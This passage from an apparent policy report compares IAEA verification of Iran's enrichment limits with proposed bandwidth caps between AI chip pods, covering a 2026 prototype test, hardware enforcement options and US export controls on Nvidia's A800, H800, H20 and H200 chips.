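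The IAEA treated the undeclared change and the particles as separate matters. On 23 January it wrote to Iran that changing the connections without notice was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which applied whether or not the 2015 deal survived. Iran supplied a revised description of the plant two days later and another on 25 February, and agreed to more frequent and intensive inspections.

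The question of the particles took longer to resolve. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60% product since November, and found nothing above 60%. Over the following weeks Iran supplied operating records, which the IAEA compared with its own measurements. In a letter of 30 March the IAEA concluded that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60%, but said it could rule out diversion only after its annual stocktaking at the plant. Inspectors did the stocktaking around the start of May and were still evaluating the results at the end of the month.

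The IAEA's wording falls short of a confirmation and leaves open the possibility that Iran briefly tried a higher level on purpose, although the sample from the cylinder is good evidence that Iran did not collect such material there. The IAEA cited the episode as proof that it could detect and report changes in time. It found the new connections after five days and had the particle results within a month. But the deal had entitled inspectors to visit every day on request until Iran ended that arrangement in February 2021. With daily visits, they could have found the change the next day.

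### What inspectors lost

Iran stopped carrying out the deal's monitoring measures on 23 February 2021. Inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement, but lost access to footage and readings from the equipment installed for the deal. Iran temporarily agreed to let the equipment keep recording and to store the data, so the IAEA could reconstruct events if governments revived the deal.

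The arrangement deteriorated quickly. In June 2021 an incident at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and severely damaged another. When Iran showed inspectors the remains in September, the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment the agency had installed to monitor the deal. Inspectors took out 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at the heavy water plant.

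The main loss was the inspectors' unbroken record of how much equipment and material Iran had made and where it was, which they call continuity of knowledge. The IAEA concluded in February 2023 that it could not restore this record for centrifuges, rotors, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate, even if Iran returned to full compliance. It would have to establish a new baseline, and could not rule out that Iran had made far more of these items than inspectors had seen. The IAEA installed new cameras in the rotor workshops at Isfahan in May 2023, after a joint statement with Iran, but still had to negotiate access to the recordings.

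The gap also weakened the case for storing the surplus centrifuges, because after February 2021 inspectors could not see the footage from the storage hall. Iran kept some of the surplus equipment in a second enrichment building at Natanz. In November 2022 it told the IAEA that it planned to start operating that building too, with room for eight more enrichment units.

### Breakout time and what Iran had learned

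The US government had promised a breakout time of at least a year for the deal's first decade. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2023) estimated that by September 2023 Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in 12 days, using 40 kilograms of its 60% enriched uranium and three or four advanced cascades. Albright had not expected such a short breakout time until after 2031. The five days inspectors took to find the change at Fordow would have been a large part of those 12 days.

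The stockpile explains most of the difference. The table gives the IAEA's estimates in kilograms of uranium, and the 60% column covers uranium in gas form.

| Date | Total enriched uranium | Enriched up to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 205 | 0 |
| 12 February 2023 | 3,761 | 88 |
| 13 May 2023 | 4,745 | 114 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 441 |

The last total is almost 49 times the deal's ceiling. With hundreds of kilograms at 60%, Iran needed so little further enrichment that a cap of 5,060 IR-1s would hardly have slowed it. To restore a long breakout time, a new agreement would have to deal with the stockpile first.

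A new agreement could not undo the experience Iran has gained with more advanced centrifuges. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could test the IR-6 only in small numbers. By early 2023, it was using full cascades of IR-6s to enrich uranium to 5% in the main hall at Natanz and to 60% at the pilot plant and at Fordow. It was also testing single IR-7, IR-8, IR-8B and IR-9 centrifuges.

How much of this experience came from the permitted research is unclear, because Iran had built full IR-2m and IR-4 cascades before the deal and ran advanced cascades without restriction from 2019. Under a revived deal, other governments could have removed the new centrifuges and the uranium, but Iran's engineers would still have known how to build and run the machines.

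### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

In November 2024 Iran and the IAEA discussed halting the growth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% and how inspectors might verify the halt, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says* (2024). Seven months later the stock had reached about 441 kilograms, which Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

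On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of years of inadequate cooperation over undeclared nuclear material and sites. According to *Iran* (2026), from the Lebanese news site Libnanews, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, Reuters reports. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

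Inspections resumed at the Bushehr power reactor at the end of August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared plants and material. Later that month the UN sanctions returned, completing the process that the three European parties to the deal had begun in August. The restored Security Council resolutions, from 2006 to 2010, require Iran to suspend all enrichment. The legal limit therefore fell from 5,060 centrifuges to zero while inspectors could not enter the enrichment plants to check.

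On 19 November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombing had not affected. The next day the board demanded reports on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iranian officials said Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran's uranium enriched to 60% had likely survived.

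Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that conditions after the attacks made normal safeguards untenable. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped verification a second time. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr, in June and September.

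The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

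As of November 2026, the IAEA can therefore confirm what happens at Bushehr and watch other sites by commercial satellite. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. The IAEA cannot verify how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, how many centrifuges exist or whether enrichment has stopped. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds uranium. IAEA guidelines say inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but they have not checked Iran's stock for about 17 months. This gap is not evidence that Iran has diverted any of the uranium.

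### Did the design limits fail, or the political bargain?

The United States' withdrawal broke the bargain of limits in return for sanctions relief before Iran breached the limits. Inspectors found that the number of centrifuges, their layout and the enrichment level at Natanz complied with the deal until mid-2019. Iran's first breaches came after its 60-day ultimatum about sanctions, and it told the IAEA about them. These dates do not support the view that the limits were inadequate and let Iran evade them while the deal was working.

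That is not a full defense of the design limits, because the negotiators also meant them to slow Iran down if it abandoned the deal. They did this with varying success. The periods in the table run from January 2016, when the limits took effect.

| Limit | Lasted | Planned | How Iran reversed it | When inspectors knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg stockpile | 3½ years | 15 years | kept the uranium it made | same day |
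| 3.67% enrichment | 3½ years | 15 years | enriched further at the existing plant | same day |
| Only IR-1s enriching at Natanz | under 4 years | 10 years | reinstalled stored machines and added new types | by November 2019 |
| No uranium at Fordow | under 4 years | 15 years | restarted cascades left in the building | a day ahead |
| Monitoring of stored machines | 5 years | 15 years | withheld the recordings, then had the cameras removed | at once |
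| Layout of the 30 IR-1 cascades | nearly 7 years | 10 years | added 120 machines | about four months ahead |

The limits that restricted only how Iran used its equipment barely delayed it once it decided to ignore them. The clearest comparison is between the two wings at Fordow. In the wing where the deal had left centrifuges standing, Iran was enriching uranium four days after it wrote to the IAEA. It had cleared the other wing in 2016 and began refitting it only in November 2022. Six months later, it was still putting in pipes and other infrastructure and had installed no centrifuges. Iran may not have been in a hurry, but the contrast suggests that removing equipment delays a state far more than ordering it to leave the equipment idle.

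The deal's promised year of breakout time was never directly tested, because Iran did not rush to make weapons-grade uranium. Iran took 23 months to go from its May 2019 announcement to 60% enrichment, and for most of that time inspectors could report each step almost immediately. Other governments had more warning than the deal had promised, but they failed to restore it before Iran's stockpile made the cascade limits irrelevant. Some of those limits would have expired in January 2026 anyway, although the 3.67% cap, which ruled out 60% uranium, would have lasted five more years.

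## Limiting the connections between groups of AI chips

An interconnect limit would restrict how a data centre connects its pods of AI chips, much as the 2015 nuclear deal restricted how Iran connected its centrifuge cascades. Many pods could still serve users at once, but they could not efficiently train one large model together.

### From the Fixed Set to draft agreements

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced the idea in 2024 as "Fixed Set". A manufacturer would supply chips in small groups, and each chip would exchange data at high speed only with the others in its group.

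The version that Scher and Thiergart published later that year puts the restriction in the networking equipment around each pod, so it also works on chips that customers already own. But inspectors would need access to the data centre, because the owner could replace that equipment.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible alternative. Each chip would hold a secret key that proves its identity, and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip would also refuse connections beyond a set number, which a regulator could raise or lower for a particular owner.

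Limits of this kind then appeared in draft agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, or individual arithmetic steps, but let existing AI services continue. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many operations.

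Article VII of the draft lets the coalition's technical body restrict the bandwidth (data per second) and latency (delay) between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". Other methods include resident inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of declared work. If the methods together do not give enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. Article VIII would restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored sites, partly because such methods could undermine the checks.

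*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and five include limits on bandwidth or latency. Aaron Scher is the first author of two of those five, so support for the limits is a little narrower than the count suggests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement like theirs.

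*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal addressed to the US export control agency, also lists fixed sets of chips and bandwidth limits among the ways to stop foreign buyers from training models without permission. It recommends a staged deadline because some of the mechanisms may need years of research. The United States had already used the speed of a chip's links as an export criterion, but dropped it in 2023 because it was too easy to get around, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

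### How much data each use moves

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In conventional training, each pod sends out a gradient, with one number for every weight, and receives the combined result. At two bytes per number, the gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes), and it crosses the pod's connection once in each direction. If the pods do this every ten seconds, the traffic is:

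671 billion weights × 2 bytes × 2 directions ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 270 GB per second

When a pod serves users, only text has to cross the connection. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With current hardware, one chip handles up to about 10,000 tokens per second, and a token takes two bytes. For a pod of 72 chips, the traffic is:

72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second

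Training needs about 10¹¹ bytes per second, 100,000 times the roughly 10⁶ that serving needs. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, sending a single gradient would take more than 15 days instead of a few seconds.

Scher and Thiergart made a similar estimate in 2024 for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The table compares the two estimates.

| | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
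| Weights in the model | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Chips in the pod | 128 | 72 |
| Time between exchanges | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Training traffic, each direction | 131 GB per second | 134 GB per second |
| Serving traffic | 85 KB per second | 1.4 MB per second |

The estimates agree closely on training, but the 2026 estimate for serving is about 17 times higher, even though its pod is smaller. It assumes 10,000 tokens per second for each chip, up from about 300 in the 2024 estimate. Serving needs more traffic as chips and software improve, so a cap that is generous today could obstruct permitted work in a few years.

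Developers can also train a model by spreading its layers over several pods. The pods then pass one another intermediate results, which are smaller than gradients but still at least 1,000 times larger than the tokens themselves. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods under their proposed cap would process 12.5 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million per second in Meta's training of Llama 3.1.

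### Choosing the cap

Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second in each direction. They started from the 131 GB per second that conventional training uses and divided it by 10,000 to allow for methods that exchange less data, which gave about 13 MB per second. They then set the cap about 100 times lower, so that training across many pods would take about 100 times as long. A three-month run would take 25 years. They presented the figure as an illustration and said that a real cap would require detailed discussions with AI developers.

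Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed 1 *megabyte* per second, which is eight times looser. On Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, this would make the most economical training only about 13 times slower, so the three-month run would take a little over three years. That would still be a serious handicap, but a determined state might accept it.

A looser cap may nevertheless be necessary. The estimate of 1.4 MB per second for a busy pod is above the 1 MB cap and 11 times the older one. If both papers' figures are right, a pod training with the most communication-efficient methods needs only about nine times as much traffic as one serving text at full speed. The 100,000-fold margin applies only to conventional training.

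Both ends of this narrower range are pessimistic. Few pods would run at the highest speed all the time, and Scher and Thiergart think that software could compress tokens to less than one bit each, compared with 16 bits in the 2026 estimate. Compression alone could widen the margin to more than 100 times. But the cap would need regular revision using current data that only the companies hold. Training methods that need less traffic weaken any cap.

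Some of the best models of 2024 fitted in the memory of about ten chips, though larger pods, of perhaps 128 chips, could serve users more efficiently. But larger pods can also do more training by themselves. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, would take two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that their draft forbids. At the same rate, 128 of them would take about three months. A cap on the links between pods could not enforce that threshold by itself, which is one reason the draft also requires other checks at every site with more than 16 such chips.

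### Loading the model

A cap also obstructs legitimate use, because a pod must load the model's weights before it can serve anyone, and the weights take up as much space as a gradient. At 125 KB per second, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose equipment with a physical switch that normally allows 1 megabit per second but occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, allows 400 gigabits per second, the standard speed inside data centres. Cameras and inspectors could check the switch's position.

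Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest another procedure, in which the owner first copies the weights to a server that the inspectors trust. Once the inspectors confirm that the pod may receive the model, the server passes it on. Software could also allow for rare bursts by measuring total traffic over a longer period. Loading moves data in only one direction, unlike conventional training.

Some companies already limit outgoing traffic for a different purpose. Anthropic, for example, does so to make model weights harder to steal, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note. This suggests that AI companies can operate with capped connections, although a limit against theft usually applies to a whole data centre, not to each pod. A limit against theft must also be lower, because a ten-hour transfer might be slow enough to discourage training but would still let a thief copy the whole model overnight.

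### The test of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 chips. A 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link joined the servers. A small program on each server recorded how much data crossed this link and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic passed a threshold.

They first ran training jobs on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and on a model with a different architecture, to check that the difference in traffic did not depend on the architecture. They then ran inference to answer text questions, make images and make five-second videos. Finally, they trained the Llama model again with a published method that lets the servers work separately and combine their results only occasionally.

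| Activity | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 1–3 GB per second |
| Answering text questions | about 10 KB per second |
| Generating images | peaks near 700 KB per second |
| Generating short videos | below 1 MB per second, with long pauses |
| Low-communication training | almost nothing, with bursts of 150–200 MB per second |

These results led to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. All three kinds of inference stayed below it once the model had loaded, while conventional training exceeded it by a factor of at least 1,000. A hard cap at that rate would have kept the training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time.

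The low-communication method cut the total data exchanged from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alarm still detected the run, because each burst was at least 150 times the limit. This is encouraging, but it was a single attempt with a basic version of the method, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call naive.

The servers stayed under the limit when generating images, but they made only one image every two seconds. The traffic consisted mostly of the finished images. If traffic rises in proportion to output, a pod that made slightly more than two images every three seconds would exceed the limit, and a commercial service could easily need more. Scher and Thiergart had anticipated this problem and suggested restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would adjust the limit to the service that each group of chips provides. An owner who demonstrated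 an unusual need could negotiate a higher limit.

The text result has a similar weakness. The measured 10 KB per second is about 1/140 of the estimate for a busy pod of 72 chips, because the test servers handled very few requests. The experiment confirms that the two uses differ greatly in traffic, but it cannot show what the limit should be for a large data centre.

### What the prototype could not do

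The most basic weakness is that the monitoring program runs on the owner's servers, so the owner controls the measurement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the program "trivially spoofable". An average developer could make it report false figures, and a state could do so more convincingly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that security hardware in the servers could sign the readings to show that nobody had altered them, but they did not build this.

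The program also monitored only the connections that the experiments used, while a real monitor would have to cover every link, including the separate networks that operators use to manage their machines. It took a reading every 15 seconds, so it could miss a short burst. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, covers some of this gap, but that threshold averages about 560 KB per second, so continuous image generation could set it off. A hard cap would avoid the sampling problem because it acts on the traffic itself.

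The test cluster differed greatly from a commercial one. Its four chips communicated within each server about 20 times more slowly than chips in a well-equipped training cluster. The models fitted on one or two chips, while companies often spread a model across dozens and divide the work in several ways at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect better hardware to give similar results, but nobody has confirmed this. They also left out research experiments, which take up much of the computing at AI companies, and other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation.

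Reinforcement learning is the most important kind of training they did not test. A developer gives an existing model many tasks, scores its attempts, and changes the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and takes up most of the computing. A capped pod can do this work at nearly full speed because the attempts consist largely of text. The cap slows only the weight updates, which are the smaller part of the job.

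The traffic estimates describe the first large training run, and developers usually apply reinforcement learning after that. A cap could therefore prevent a state from training a large new model but still let it improve one it already has. The improved weights would still have to reach the pods that produce the attempts, so the rules on loading models might matter as much as the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to find out whether reinforcement learning under a cap leads to significant gains in capability.

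They did not test partial-weight training either, which adjusts only a small fraction of a model's weights and so gives the pods less to exchange. Scher and Thiergart add that most of the computation for training may one day go to generating data with existing models, which a cap would not slow.

### Cables, limiting devices and fixed groups

The simplest way to impose a cap is to remove the fast cables between pods and leave only a slow connection. Inspectors could see that this had been done. Ordinary network cables are too fast, however, because even a basic one usually carries at least 1 gigabit per second, 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had altered the approved cables or hidden another connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

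A limiting device gives finer control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit in a server rack that holds several chips. The limiter runs on data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, so it may be easier to protect than a program on the owner's server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count the prototype's success as support for the approach, and their own measurements show where a limiter might set its threshold.

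A related device, the network tap, copies the traffic so that someone can check what the chips are doing. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes equipment that captures everything on a link and computes a short digital fingerprint of it, which inspectors could later use to test whether the owner's records are genuine. A tap can support more detailed checks than a limiter, but it has to handle the traffic's contents, which may include trade secrets. A limiter only has to measure how much data passes, so the owner can encrypt all of it.

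Published costs for taps give a rough idea of what a limiter might cost. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's total cost, and tapping its internal links about 0.2% to 1.5%. A limit between pods would go on the internal links. A limiter may be cheaper than a tap because it doesn't have to copy or analyse anything, but the cost of a secure version is unknown.

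The most permanent solution would be to build the fixed group into the chips, so that the owner could not undo it by changing a cable. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip is authorised to connect only with the others in its pod. A protected component checks for changes to the chip's internal software and for additional chips, and disables the pod if it finds either.

Limiting the size of a cluster is difficult because a single chip or network switch can detect only its immediate neighbours and may be unable to measure the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to chips in the same group. The H100 can already encrypt the data it exchanges with its server's main processor, but its fast links to other chips would probably need additional circuits. A few compromised devices might also be enough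 to weaken the limit for a whole cluster, so cheating could cost the owner much less than breaking into every chip.

Fixed groups have practical disadvantages too. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner could securely replace a broken one. The designer also has to choose the group's size years before anyone knows how large future models will be. A group that is too small may be unable to serve those models, while one that is too large can do more training by itself.

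| Method | Cost | Permanence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cables between pods | low | the owner can reconnect the pods quickly | mostly existing equipment, but needs unusually slow connections |
| Limiting device | moderate, probably around the cost of a tap | the owner can remove it or switch it off | prototype in 2026; Scher and Thiergart estimated less than two years |
| Fixed group built into the chip | high, with a new chip design and harder repairs | lasts as long as the chip, unless someone defeats its protection | years of development, then a new generation of chips |

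Scher and colleagues think secure on-chip mechanisms need two to five more years of development. They cite an estimate that producing enough new chips might take about four years after that, although they hope owners could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. These estimates cover on-chip controls in general, and a fixed group might need more or less time.

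CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommended starting with tamper-evident chips, which show permanent traces of interference. These chips could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations could resist tampering more strongly and need fewer inspections. A government could therefore begin with cables or limiting devices under close inspection, then require built-in groups when they become available.

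Scher and Thiergart point out that switchable equipment makes an agreement easier to accept, because a country could lift the limit if large training runs became safe or if it left the agreement. They add that it makes the agreement easier to break if a country's policy changes, as it did when the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. A limit fixed in the chip would survive such a change for as long as the chips remained in use, but inspectors could not tighten it when training methods improved. O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap could be loosened or tightened, but they do not know whether a regulator could change it remotely without giving attackers a way to change it too.

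## Chips slowed for export: the A800, H800 and H20

No government has capped the links between pods. The nearest thing to a real-world trial of capped AI hardware is Chinese companies' training of large models on chips whose links Nvidia deliberately slowed. Nvidia began selling these chips in late 2022 to stay within new US export rules. The United States wrote the rules to hold back China's military use of AI and supercomputers, not to separate inference from training as an interconnect limit would. China had not agreed to the rules, and no inspectors checked what buyers did with the chips.

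### The rule of October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. The bureau argued that China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and the surveillance of its citizens.

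A chip needed a licence only if it met both of these thresholds:

- a transfer rate of at least 600 GB per second, adding up all its connections in both directions except those to its memory
- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each

For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion and has links of 600 GB per second, so it only just met both thresholds. Its successor, the H100, was well above them.

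Nvidia could escape the rule by lowering either figure. It cut the link speed and left the processing power alone.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| *2022 threshold* | *4,800* | *600* |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 |

The H800 had more than three times the threshold score for processing and still needed no licence.

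The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher rate, so a setting that buyers could reverse would not have been enough. Nvidia had to build the slower speed into the product, making it an intrinsic feature in nuclear terms. Checking was much lighter than in any of the nuclear cases. Exporters used the highest performance figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

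### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

The best evidence of how much the slower links hindered training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model with 671 billion weights on 2,048 H800s. The main run took less than two months and 2.664 million chip-hours, and later stages raised the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In its own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

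DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, though many readers took it as the price of developing the model. The figure left out earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, methods and data. DeepSeek also used one of its reasoning models to teach V3 to solve problems step by step, and the total excludes the cost of developing that model. Because the figure is based on a rental price for chips, it also does not show what the company spent on buying chips and paying engineers.

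*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper on how much AI progress depends on hardware, makes the most common argument that the cap did little. It compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million hours to train on the faster H100 and performed no better. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

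The elevenfold difference in hours comes mostly from the number of weights each model uses per token and has little to do with links. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so by this rough measure an H800 did about as much work per hour as an H100. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process faster, and that speedup may have hidden a loss from the slower links.

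A general formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts that training a model like V3 takes about 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth less than DeepSeek reported. This independent estimate makes the reported figure more credible and suggests that slower links did not add much to training time, although the formula was not designed to isolate the effect of link speed.

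DeepSeek had to work around slow communication between servers, and it lists overcoming this bottleneck among its main contributions. It did so largely by letting chips exchange data while they went on calculating. Nvidia had slowed the links inside a server, so that change can explain only part of the bottleneck. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was talking about access to chips in general, and his complaint fits the view that the controls hurt Chinese developers mainly by limiting how many good chips they could buy.

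Nobody can measure the H800's exact penalty without a matching run on H100s. Using the H800 probably made DeepSeek's training somewhat less efficient and took a good deal of engineering time, but DeepSeek still produced a competitive model. It also published its methods, so other developers did not have to solve the same problem from scratch.

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, at a cost of about $0.53 million. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that an interconnect limit would slow least.

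### Why the 2023 rule dropped the link test

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the thresholds. The agency had found that chips outside the old rule could give "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The old rule exempted any chip with slow enough links, however much processing power it had.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" from the criteria. In the rule itself, the agency replied to one public comment that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new thresholds do not include it.

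The agency now judged a chip on its total processing performance, which is close to the old score, and on its performance density, which is that total divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Data-centre chips for China fell into two groups:

- Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if the total was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
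- Exporters had to notify the agency and wait up to 25 days if the total was between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if it was at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. If Nvidia had cut an A100 in half, each half would have a total of about 2,500, well below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, so it would need a licence. To pass, a manufacturer has to make the chip less powerful for its size, which raises the cost of each unit of computing.

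### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was about as large as the H100 but had a total processing performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have triggered a notification. Nvidia could restore full-speed links because the agency's rules no longer restricted link speed.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
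|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

This made the H20 much weaker for training but strong for serving users. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, and the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's. Memory speed often matters more when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the weights it needs from memory for every new token. The H20's memory was about a fifth faster than the H100's.

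The H20 therefore resembled an inference chip more closely than the H800 did, although the rule's authors did not intend this. It could still train models. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 took nearly seven H20s, and their fast links made it practical to connect them. The rule made training more expensive but did not limit the size of a training run.

The H20 also shows how quickly manufacturers design to a published limit. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the 2023 rule was partly meant to stop companies from selling chips engineered to fall just below the thresholds. Nvidia responded with the H20, another such chip. Research reactor fuel enriched to 19.75% is also just under its 20% limit, but it serves the limit's purpose. The H20 preserved as much of the restricted ability as the rule allowed. Nvidia wanted to sell chips and its buyers wanted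 to use them, so neither had a reason to support the regulator's aim.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would restrict the new chip the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export that chip or any other matching its memory speed or link speed. This restored link speed as a criterion about 18 months after officials had dropped it. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

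The US government reversed course in July 2025 and told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and sales remained small.

### The H200, sold without a cut

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory. Nvidia did not have to slow the chip, although its total processing performance is more than three times the 2023 threshold. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions the new policy set instead. Officials would review applications case by case, exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese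 buyers had to follow screening procedures.

Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. But in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

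China also had reason to refuse American chips, because it wanted its companies to use domestic processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The American allowance for each company was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Financial Express reports that by November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

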